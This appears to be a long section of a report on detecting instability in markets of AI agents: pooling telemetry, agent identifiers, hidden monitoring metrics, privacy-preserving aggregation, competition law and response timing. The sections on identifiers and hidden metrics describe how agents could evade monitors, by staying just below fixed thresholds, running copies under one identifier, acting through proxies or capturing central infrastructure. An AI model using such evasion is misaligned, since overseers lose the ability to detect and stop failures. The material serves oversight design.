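Combining these records is difficult because they identify the same agent differently. Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a software company. The model provider's record shows the software company's account, which is also used for hundreds of other customers. The supplier's content-delivery network records the address of a rented cloud machine, and the payment network records the manufacturer's company card. Nothing in the three records shows that they concern one agent. An analyst who pooled them could count the agent three times,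 or mistake its consecutive steps for three agents reacting to one another.

Following a request across agents can be difficult even within one system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

Websites can try to recognize agents by their behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested this on a purpose-built website with agents from six software frameworks. The test used the timing of requests, details of the encrypted connection and web requests, and actions on the page. No single feature was sufficient, but together they separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. That result applies to known frameworks on a test site, and a software update could change the features. Recognizing an agent's framework also doesn't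 reveal who operates the agent.

Timing can also link records from different vantage points. Suppose a network has 10,000 clients, each with a 5% chance of being active in any given second. A tool call recorded by the model provider would match about 500 of them by chance. About 25 of those would also match a second call, and about one would match a third. After four calls, probably only the right client is left. This method works only if clients act independently and the agent keeps the same address. Because timing can link records this way, removing names from pooled records would not make them anonymous.

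### Identifiers for agents

Observers could follow an agent across operators if it presented the same identifier everywhere. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses identifiers together with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A related proposal, *IDs for AI Systems*, attaches identifiers to individual instances, such as one chat session, rather than to a whole model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes requiring every agent in a controlled market, including those created by other agents, to hold an unforgeable cryptographic identifier. Each identifier would be listed in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner.

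There are three main objections:

- **Privacy.** An identifier that works everywhere lets anyone with several sets of records follow a firm's searches, negotiations and purchases. Indicators need a stable identifier but not a legal name, so a directory could keep the two apart and release the name only in an investigation. The timing example shows that this protection is incomplete.
- **Evasion.** An operator could run 1,000 copies under one identifier, or let an agent use a browser as a person would. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that owners can delete, restart or copy agents, and that agents can act through proxies.
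- **Concentration of power.** Whoever runs the directory could exclude a competitor or watch a whole market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture such central infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon.

If only a few agents avoid identification, and they do so at random, observers can still estimate the branching ratio from a sample. Evasion is a much more serious problem for early warning if the agents that avoid identification are also the ones driving a cascade.

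### Monitoring with hidden metrics

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that general intelligence could first arise in a network of specialized agents instead of a single system. They propose markets with four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

The monitoring layer would continuously track interactions, transactions, dependencies and flows of information. Software would do most of this tracking, since agents may interact far too often for people to check. Warning signs would include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and a burst of newly created tools. The response would begin with local measures such as higher fees or limits on requests, and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity.

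Tomašev and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds would fail because advanced agents would learn to stay just below them. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They therefore want metrics that keep changing and are hidden from participants, as in a financial audit.

Suppose an alarm goes off above 100 orders a minute. An agent that knows this can send 99 without triggering it. If the market instead draws a secret threshold at random between 50 and 100 each day, sending 99 orders a minute triggers the alarm on 98% of days. This makes the alarm harder to evade but causes many false alarms, since a harmless agent that sends 70 triggers it on 40% of days.

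Changing the metrics also undermines the baseline, unless the market always records the same raw data and changes only the statistics that trigger an alarm. It could then compute each statistic for earlier periods. Outsiders would still struggle to check the false-alarm rate of a secret metric, so an independent auditor would need access.

The proposal assumes data that is not available from any vantage point in the table. Agents would trade in an environment partly sealed off from the Internet, with every channel in and out defined and monitored. A tamper-proof ledger would record their transactions and decisions, and standard logs would record prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment. Tomašev and colleagues say that the framework is for a future network, not today's agents, and that many of its parts are still undeveloped. They report no test of whether its warning signs precede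 a failure.

### What public authorities can demand

Authorities can already compel companies to hand over some information, but mostly about individual models or incidents. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Separate rules require automatic logging for high-risk uses, but they do not yet apply in late 2026 and would probably not cover an agent that buys bearings.

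California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Financial supervisors have broader access to the firms they oversee. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major. Firms must also keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which together can show that many firms depend on the same supplier. In Britain, the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have worked together on monitoring agent tools. Stein notes that surveys of regulated firms can cover private, high-stakes uses that registries miss, but may lag new developments by months or a year.

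A company writes an incident report after something has gone wrong and includes what it considers relevant. Telemetry also covers ordinary days, and nobody can count false alarms without that data. None of the laws described here requires a continuous feed of interactions between different operators' agents. If quotes in the bearing market ran out of control for ten minutes and then recovered, probably no one would have to report it.

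## Pooling telemetry among rival operators

The firms in the bearing market could give a common monitor data that no authority requires, but they have reasons to refuse. Agents' logs contain customers' data, which contracts and privacy law protect. A minute-by-minute record of a supplier's quotes would let a rival work out the supplier's pricing rule. A log that traces a cascade back to one firm's agent could become evidence in a claim for damages. Competitors that tell one another their prices may also break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists antitrust, trade secrets and liability among the legal risks for AI developers that coordinate. Confidentiality also delayed the Spanish data after the Iberian blackout.

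How much a firm gives away depends on what it sends:

| What operators send | What the monitor learns about one supplier | What the monitor can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Every quote, customer and tool call | Any indicator |
| Aggregates, such as calls per second | The supplier's activity, second by second | Totals and comparisons between operators |
| Masked inputs to a joint calculation | Only what the result reveals | Only what the operators agreed to calculate |

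### Three operators and six random numbers

Suppose the agents of operators A, B and C made 120, 340 and 90 tool calls in the last second. The operators want to know the total, 550, without disclosing their own counts. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, which means adding or subtracting 1,000 until a result lies between 0 and 999. Each operator then privately sends each of the others a random number from that range:

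| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | | 700 | 250 |
| From B | 410 | | 880 |
| From C | 65 | 530 | |

Each operator adds the numbers it received to its own count, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result:

- A: 120 + 410 + 65 − 700 − 250 = −355, which becomes 645
- B: 340 + 700 + 530 − 410 − 880 = 280
- C: 90 + 250 + 880 − 65 − 530 = 625

The published numbers add up to 1,550, which is 550 modulo 1,000. Each of the six random numbers is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The 645 alone reveals nothing about A's count, because every possible count was equally likely to produce it.

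*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed this method for banks. It argues that regulators lacked the data for an early warning before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, but that forcing firms to publish trade secrets would discourage innovation. The paper demonstrates the method on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The masked series look like noise, but their sum equals the true total exactly. The loan figures were already public, so the demonstration illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test whether banks would take part.

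The operators can also calculate a concentration index, the sum of the squared counts divided by the square of their sum, by running the protocol once for the counts and once for their squares. The index is 0.46 for the three operators, compared with 0.33 if they were equally active.

The proof of secrecy assumes that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. If A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total and obtain C's. If C's connection fails after the exchange, some masks no longer cancel and the total is meaningless. C can also lie about its count. Abbe and colleagues argue that guaranteed privacy removes the main motive for lying, but a supplier whose agents drive a cascade might still underreport to avoid a limit on orders.

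They also suggest that a real-time index of hedging in S&P 500 futures could have warned of the Flash Crash. That is speculation. The index would have had to update within minutes, because prices began to fall steeply nine minutes after the large selling program started.

### Prio: shares for a few servers

With 50 operators, the masking protocol needs 2,450 random numbers for every total. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) avoids this by having each participant split its number into random shares, one for each of a few servers. With two servers, A could split 120 into 873 and 247, which add up to 1,120, or 120 modulo 1,000. Each server adds the shares it receives and publishes only its sum, and adding these sums gives the total. If an operator fails to report, the servers leave it out.

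Privacy holds as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are, since any server can corrupt it by publishing a wrong sum.

A participant could also spoil the total by submitting an absurd number, which the servers can't detect from the shares. In Prio, each submission therefore includes a proof that the number lies within a permitted range, and the servers check the proof together without access to the number. They can't check whether the number is true, so a supplier that made 340 calls can still report 300.

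Prio's measured overhead is modest. On five servers in the United States and Europe, it was 5.7 times slower than collecting the same data without privacy, compared with 267 times slower for an older kind of proof. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each participant needed 26 milliseconds of computing, and the servers processed a submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. At that rate, they could just about keep up with 50 operators that each report ten times a second. Each result would also be delayed by the tens of milliseconds that messages take to cross the Atlantic.

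### A draft Internet standard with a waiting rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, is preparing a common protocol for running Prio and similar methods. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is still a draft, with its 20th version published on 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but the text awaits a formal write-up and depends on another unfinished document.

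The protocol, DAP for short, uses exactly two servers and passes the totals to a collector. Three of its privacy rules affect early warning:

- **The servers release a total only after a minimum number of reports.** If the minimum is 100 and 50 operators report once a second, a total appears every two seconds at best. For agents that recover in 50 milliseconds, that is 40 relaxation times between measurements, far too coarse for autocorrelation.
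- **They release each batch only once and reject reports that arrive later.** An overloaded operator may report late just when its load matters most, and the total would then fall.
- **They count each report at most once.** A collector therefore can't ask for the same data again in overlapping windows, although it can combine totals it already has.

Geoghegan and colleagues let users set the minimum batch size. If too few reports arrive, they suggest lengthening the reporting period, while weighing the delay against urgency. Their examples are a total every hour or every 10 million reports. Batches would fill much sooner with reports from individual agents than with reports from operators. If 10,000 agents each report once a second, 100 reports arrive in 10 milliseconds. The two servers should also use different cloud providers, because a provider hosting both could recombine the shares.

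### What a monitor can compute from sums

| Indicator | Are sums enough? | What each operator submits |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation of the total load | Yes | Its count in each time step |
| Branching ratio, corrected for missing events | Yes, if the participants are a fair sample | Its count in each time step |
| Branching ratio from parent identifiers | Yes, if callers pass the identifiers on | Agent runs, and runs with a parent |
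| Average correlation between operators | Yes | Its counts, and their variance over the window |
| Median | Only at high cost | A histogram of its values |
| Hawkes process with exact delays | No | The time of every event |
| Size and path of a cascade across firms | No | Linked traces |

For the fourth row, a monitor can detect herding from each operator's variance and the variance of the total, without seeing any operator's individual series. Suppose each of 50 operators finds a variance of 4 in its own call counts. If they acted independently, the total would have a variance of 200. If the total's variance is 1,180 instead, the extra 980 comes from call counts rising and falling together. Dividing 980 by the 2,450 ordered pairs of operators gives an average covariance of 0.4, and dividing that by the variance of 4 gives an average correlation of 0.1.

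A monitor that had only totals across operators could raise an alarm, but it couldn't identify which operators were herding or where to intervene. It also couldn't go back and calculate an indicator that nobody had thought of beforehand.

### What privacy noise does to a warning

An exact total can still reveal a single event to anyone who knows all the others. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published number. One event can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65.

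Laplace noise is the usual choice. Its variance is 2(Δ/ε)², where Δ is the most that one event can change the count. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the noise variance is 8. If the true counts have a variance of 4 and an autocorrelation of 0.9, the measured variance is 4 + 8 = 12. The noise is independent from one count to the next, so the measured autocorrelation is 0.9 × 4/12, or 0.3.

The table shows how the indicators change when the recovery rate halves. The last column gives the window needed to detect the change from the variance, using the same criterion that gave 79 relaxation times for clean data.

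| ε per count | Noise variance | Measured variance | Measured autocorrelation | Window, in relaxation times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 4 to 8 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 79 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 to 8.5 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 0.60 to 0.76 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 to 16 | 0.30 to 0.47 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 204 to 208 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 14,700 |

At ε = 0.5 the indicators look badly distorted, but the analyst can subtract the known noise variance, so the warning takes only about 50% longer. At ε = 0.1 the warning is practically lost. In DAP, each of the two servers can add its own noise so that the data stay private even if the other server is dishonest. This doubles the noise variance to 16, lowers the autocorrelation to 0.18 and lengthens the window to about 180 relaxation times. Changing ε also changes the baseline. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the measured variance of a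 perfectly stable market.

Repeated releases use up the privacy allowance, because the parameters add up for everyone whose data enter more than one release. A single tool call falls within one second, so if a count is published every second, the call's total is only 0.5. If the same call also entered a count per minute and a count per tool, its total would be 1.5. A customer whose agents make a call every second adds 0.5 with each release. After ten seconds that customer's total is 5, and the factor has grown from 1.65 to 148.

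Keeping this customer's total at 1 for a whole day would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 122,000 calls to every count. More refined accounting reduces that to a few thousand but allows a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. Either level of noise would obscure the counts in the example.

Noise sized to hide single events doesn't hide an operator's total activity. Concealing whether a supplier made 0 or 100 calls requires a sensitivity Δ of 100, which raises the noise variance at ε = 0.5 from 8 to 80,000. It may be more practical to give one trusted body the exact totals and have it publish only alarms.

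### ASIAS, where competing airlines share flight data

US airlines already have such a body. In October 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). According to the FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020), the programme faced considerable challenges and began with only a few carriers, manufacturers, and representatives of government and labour. They first wrote rules for governance, converting the data and removing identities.

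Airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential data: digital recordings of routine flights and employees' voluntary reports of safety problems. ASIAS combines them with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the airlines' data without their identities.

*FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, describes MITRE's duties to keep the data confidential, calculate all aggregated results, and use the data only for information sharing, as the ASIAS Executive Board directs. According to the current ASIAS website, the United States Aerospace Safety Team is responsible for safeguarding participants' trust and the integrity of each analysis.

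Membership grew slowly. In August 2015, Flight Safety Foundation counted 45 airlines and 15 operators of business aircraft, and credited the newcomers' willingness to join partly to groundwork on pooling flight data about 15 years earlier. By April 2019, the business-aviation association NBAA (2019) reported 47 airlines, 88 business operators, 12 universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance firms. NBAA also explains that small operators benefit because many don't fly enough to learn their risks from their own data.

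It is hard to tell whether ASIAS has made flying safer. MITRE says it enabled dramatic improvements over 15 years, but MITRE helped launch the programme and does its analysis, and nobody can observe the same airlines without it. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, the inspector general's summary, is more reserved and reports that advanced capabilities and inspectors' access remained limited. Limited access may be part of why airlines agree to share data, since they have less to fear if their own inspectors can't freely search it.

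The arrangement would suit agents in that a steward with detailed records can link interactions before removing names, and can test new indicators on old data. But the steward's job would be harder with agent data, because monitoring is meant to detect connections between firms. Airline analysts can discard identities without losing much, since one airline's rough landing doesn't cause another's. The arrangement may also be too slow, as ASIAS is used to find safety trends and nothing in its record shows that such a body could issue a warning within seconds.

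### Bodies that share incidents

Most industry bodies share information about particular threats. Banks share information on cyberattacks through FS-ISAC. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of AI models. Like incident reports to authorities, these exchanges don't include data from normal operation.

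Finance also has an example closer to ASIAS. Dealers in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, set up Markit in 2001 to pool their confidential prices. Abbe and colleagues note that Markit releases the same data to all customers at the same time. Competitors will therefore pool even prices if they all need the result, though prices are what competition authorities worry about most.

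### US competition law without its safe harbours

American antitrust law doesn't ban all exchanges of information between rivals, but a court may treat one as part of an agreement to fix prices or limit output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission used to offer firms safe harbours in their guidance for health care, which they withdrew in 2023. The guidance protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each statistic, and no firm's data made up more than 25% of it. It would hardly have helped operators pool telemetry, because three-month-old data are too old to warn them of instability.

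In December 2024 the FTC and DOJ also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these contained "antitrust safety zones" meant to make enforcement more predictable. FTC and DOJ (2026) concede that the withdrawal left industry without guidance in an important area. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* notes that they had not yet released a draft.

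A 2014 joint statement on cyber threats is more useful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies considered well-designed sharing of technical information, such as attack signatures, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not give the same assurance about sharing prices, output, costs or customers. Retry rates and error counts would probably count as technical information, but quotes and orders would not. Call rates could reveal a firm's output.

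The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firms legal protection when they share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the government or one another. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that this date had not changed.

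The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not acted on the bill by early November (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Even if Congress renews the act, the law would probably not cover ordinary telemetry from pricing agents, because a price spiral can happen without an attack.

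### A special rule for AI firms?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI developers can coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, sees no need for an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI says its current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't require a waiver.

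Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption might cover information about a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not about unstable bearing prices. A manufacturer that only uses agents may also not count as an AI company.

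The legal risk is more than theoretical. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September 2026 suit that accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The claim concerns the pace of development, not telemetry, but a firm's lawyers may still worry about pooling data with rivals. Firms can ask the DOJ to review a specific plan before they start, and its acting antitrust chief has offered to meet with AI developers.

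### European guidance

EU law has no fixed safe harbour for information exchange either. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the assessment depends on how sensitive, recent and detailed the information is, how often firms exchange it, and who receives it. Exchanging current or planned prices carries the highest risk. Exchanging aggregates that conceal individual firms carries much less, and firms can use an independent third party to limit access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also explicitly permits financial firms to exchange information on cyber threats.

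The Commission's concern applies especially to agents. If pricing agents received the market's average quote every second, they could use it to keep prices high without any firm telling them to. A monitor could avoid this by collecting retry rates and queue lengths instead of quotes wherever those are enough to detect instability, and by withholding the live totals from the agents it watches.

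## Would a warning arrive in time?

Even with good data, a monitor in the bearing market could raise its alarm too late. A warning helps only if

time from the first recorded change to the failure > accumulating + transporting + computing + deciding + acting

The monitor has to accumulate enough data to recognize a problem, and the other four delays must fit into the time that remains.

Suppose a faulty instruction spreads from one purchasing agent to others, and the market fails once 1,024 agents follow it, which takes ten doublings. The monitor can't tell the cascade from ordinary errors until 32 agents are affected, after five doublings. Logs take 15 seconds to arrive, the calculation takes one second, and blocking the instruction takes five seconds. An automatic system decides at once, while people take an hour, the time OpenAI's new rules allow for notifying staff and checking the most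 serious alerts.

| | Doubles every 10 seconds | Doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accumulate data | 50 seconds | 5 hours |
| Time left after that | 50 seconds | 5 hours |
| Automatic response | 21 seconds; 137 agents affected | 21 seconds; 32 agents affected |
| Human response | 1 hour; far too late | 1 hour; 64 agents affected |

Another 30 seconds of transport delay would make even the automatic response too late for the fast cascade. With the slow one, people have time to check the alarm and still stop the cascade early.

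A larger population provides little extra time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* shows that the time a worm needs to infect much of a population grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and 1.8 infections an hour from each infected one, the estimated time is about 7 hours. Ten times as many computers would add only 1.3 hours if the infection rate stayed the same.

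### Before the tipping point and after it

In both examples the cascade has already started. To detect it, a monitor needs event counts that are only seconds old, from wherever the cascade might begin, and the normal background rate for comparison. Records of which event caused which also help. Warning that the market is slowly losing stability requires a long record of a suitable observable and a baseline from comparable agents, but these data can arrive much more slowly.

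The same failure can call for both a human response and an automatic one. Suppose prices initially recover from a shock in 10 minutes, and the agents' reactions strengthen steadily over 30 days until the market tips. The recovery rate has halved after three quarters of that time, and detecting this from the variance takes a 13-hour window of data. If the data are clean and the market doesn't tip early, people would have about a week to respond. If they did nothing and a cascade then doubled every 10 seconds, only an automatic response could stop it.

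### A faster approach leaves less warning

In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) measured how the speed at which a system approaches instability affects warning time. They used a Rijke tube, a one-metre duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. Above about 600 watts of heater power, heat and sound reinforce each other, and the air begins to oscillate strongly. Similar oscillations can damage gas turbines and make rocket engines fail.

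The researchers raised the heater's voltage at different constant rates, recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second and computed several indicators from one-second windows. The variance rose steeply only when the strong oscillation began. Skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution, did not give an adequate warning either.

Two other indicators changed well before the onset. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose, and the alarm level was 0.4. The Hurst exponent fell as a regular rhythm emerged from the noise, and the alarm level was 0.1. With *r* as the rate at which the voltage rose, the warning time τ followed these rules:

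- autocorrelation: τ ∝ *r*^(−0.76)
- Hurst exponent: τ ∝ *r*^(−0.84)

Doubling the rate multiplies the first warning time by 2^(−0.76), or 0.59, which is a 41% reduction. The warning time from the Hurst exponent falls by 44%. At ten times the rate, 17% of the first warning time and 14% of the Hurst exponent's remain. The uncertainty in the −0.76 exponent is ±0.10, so doubling the rate shortens the first warning time by between 37% and 45%.

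If the alarm always came the same number of volts before the onset, doubling the rate of voltage increase would halve the warning time. The warning time fell by less than that because the tube lagged behind the heater. At 120 millivolts a second, the strong oscillation began about 470 watts above the level that was critical when the power changed slowly. So when the voltage rose faster, the alarm came more volts before the onset, though the warning time was still shorter.

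If the bearing market followed the first rule, doubling the speed of approach would cut a week's notice to about four days. But the exponents come from one apparatus, and Pavithran and Sujith's own simulation gave different ones. The autocorrelation also depended on background noise. Without added measurement noise, it was high from the start in the simulation. Pavithran and Sujith found no false alarms at constant voltage, but they describe those tests as far below the tipping point, where false alarms are least likely.

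### How fast must a block be?

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly and how widely defenders would have to act against a cascade already under way, in this case a spreading computer worm. The defenders' reaction time covers detecting the worm, informing every participant and activating the block.

They modelled Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable computers, each of which sent 10 packets a second to random addresses once infected. A defence succeeded if it kept infections to 1% after 24 hours, with 95% certainty. They compared two defences:

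- **Blacklisting** blocks each infected computer's address. It worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes.
- **Content filtering** blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. It worked if the reaction time was under two hours.

The 20-minute limit corresponds to a branching ratio of 1. An infected computer needs an average of 2³²/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find a victim. If the defenders block the infected computer sooner, it infects fewer than one other computer on average, and the outbreak dies out. The same calculation for Slammer gives a limit of 14 seconds.

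For a worm sending 100 packets a second, keeping infections below 10% required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. *Internet Quarantine* also gives 18 minutes for keeping infections below 1%, but that fits poorly with its two-hour result for Code Red. A worm ten times as fast should allow a tenth of that time, or 12 minutes.

Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads. Without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average after four hours, but more than 80% in the fastest 5% of runs. Defenders who plan for an average cascade will therefore sometimes respond too late.

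Those limits assume that everyone takes part. The next table shows content filtering against Code Red with a two-hour reaction time and partial participation.

| Who filters | Paths between vulnerable computers covered | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of networks, for their own customers | 75% | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected networks | 95% | Less than half |
| The 40 best-connected networks | 98% | Less than 5% |

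Even the 100 best-connected networks could not hold the worm that sent 100 packets a second below 18% infection, however fast they reacted. They covered about 99% of the paths, but the worm still spread through the remaining ones.

For agents, this favours blocking at model providers and shared tools, because many interactions pass through them. A faulty instruction may be harder to recognize than Code Red, though, because each agent can reword it. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code with every infection, content filtering would do no better than blacklisting.

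### Comparing the cases

The table compares the systems that researchers, regulators and companies have monitored.

| Case | Sampling interval | Course of the failure | Time to detection | Fastest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 1 month | Decades, if it happens | Decades, with a 50-year window | None tested |
| Beehives, 2018 | 20 minutes | One season | No reliable alarm | Inspection by a beekeeper |
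| Flash Crash, 2010 | Every order and trade | About 13 minutes from the start of the selling program to the pause | About 4 minutes into the steep fall | Automatic five-second pause |
| North American blackout, 2003 | A few seconds | Almost 2 hours, then about 7 minutes | Alarm software failed | Disconnecting customers by hand |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Fractions of a second | 27 seconds from the first disconnection to the collapse | Seconds, by automatic protection | Automatic load shedding, without success |
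| Slammer, 2003 | Every packet | 10 minutes to infect 90% of victims | Seconds in principle | Blocking by hand, within an hour |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Every message | Nearly 54 hours from the main board's creation to the break-in | Under 3 days at Hugging Face, 8.3 at OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out within 3 days |

The ocean and hive records were too short.

In the 2003 blackout and the Hugging Face break-in, useful data existed but did not lead to action. The agents in the break-in worked at machine speed, but OpenAI's responders had read some of their messages two weeks earlier, so a person who took a whole day to decide would still have had 13 days to act.

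The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to act. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes.

The final cascade in the Iberian blackout was too fast for people to respond to. The automatic response was fast but unsuited to the failure. Modern Power Systems reports that load shedding, which disconnects customers automatically, could not stop the collapse because the problem was excessive voltage.

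The Flash Crash is harder to classify. The pause came after most of the fall, and prices soon began to recover, but one case is not enough to show that the pause caused the recovery.

### The cost of a false trigger

A cheap automatic response can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose a one-minute pause in the bearing market costs €1,000 and a price spiral costs €1 million. If the pause always prevents the spiral, it pays off when more than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. One false alarm a day and one real spiral a year would easily meet that condition. At the same cost per minute, closing the market for a day would cost €1.44 million, more than the spiral.

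Blocking participants is often less precise than a short pause. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) simulated the blacklisting of networks that sent a lot of malicious traffic. When the policy covered networks of every size, raising the accepted loss of legitimate traffic from 10% to 15% reduced malicious traffic by only a further 23%.

Protective relays disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a limit, but this can spread a failure, as it did in the Iberian blackout. Purchasing agents that all stopped trading at the same price could cause a similar problem for suppliers.

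AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automatic protection removed healthy equipment during a cloud failure on 20 October 2025. This happened in the company's load balancers, which distribute connections among servers. A separate program regularly checks the servers and removes any that appear to have failed.

1. After an earlier outage, new servers entered service before their network settings had fully arrived.
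2. Some checks therefore failed even though the servers were healthy. The load balancers removed these servers and restored them when the next check succeeded.
3. The alternating results overloaded the checking program and delayed further checks.
4. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service.

Customers began getting connection errors at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time. Monitoring detected the problem 82 minutes later. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36, more than four hours after the errors began, which restored the healthy capacity. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove in such a failover.

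Always-on rate limits can help without any warning. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, discusses a proposal to limit how often each computer contacts new ones. According to the paper, this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer adopted it, without greatly disturbing most legitimate traffic.

If a similar limit slowed the agent cascade from doubling every 10 seconds to doubling every 100, the automatic response would stop it at 37 agents instead of 137. A human response that took an hour would still be too late. The limit would also delay a buyer with a good reason to contact many new suppliers at once.

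### Oscillations from delayed responses

An automatic response can cause instability if it relies on old data. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models agents that gain from breaking rules and a regulator that punishes them more often as violations increase. The regulator's information is always Δ time units old. Near the resting point, the deviation *u* from the normal share of rule-breakers follows

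d*u*/d*t* = −*b* *u*(*t* − Δ)

Without a delay, the deviation shrinks with a relaxation time of 1/*b*. With a delay of Δ, the resting point is stable only if *b*Δ < π/2, so the delay must be less than about 1.57 relaxation times. Beyond that limit, punishment peaks after violations have begun to fall, then weakens as they rise again.

Suppose a limit on orders that used current data would settle the bearing market with a relaxation time of five minutes. By this formula, the same limit would cause lasting oscillations if its data were more than about eight minutes old. A stronger reaction shortens the delay that the system can tolerate. In Itkin's numerical example, doubling the sharpness of the regulator's response cuts the longest stable delay from 0.47 to 0.25 time units.

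Itkin then simulated networks of 240 agents with three kinds of behaviour. Fixed agents ignored the regulator, reactive agents responded only to its latest alarm signal, and learning agents also took past rewards and punishments into account. The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each condition ended in what Itkin calls runaway.

| Delay, in simulation steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
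|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of rule-breakers exceeded 40% at some point in its second half. The share oscillated widely rather than growing endlessly, and its average over that half never exceeded 30%. The learning agents remembered past punishment, which made them less likely to exploit every temporary drop in the alarm.

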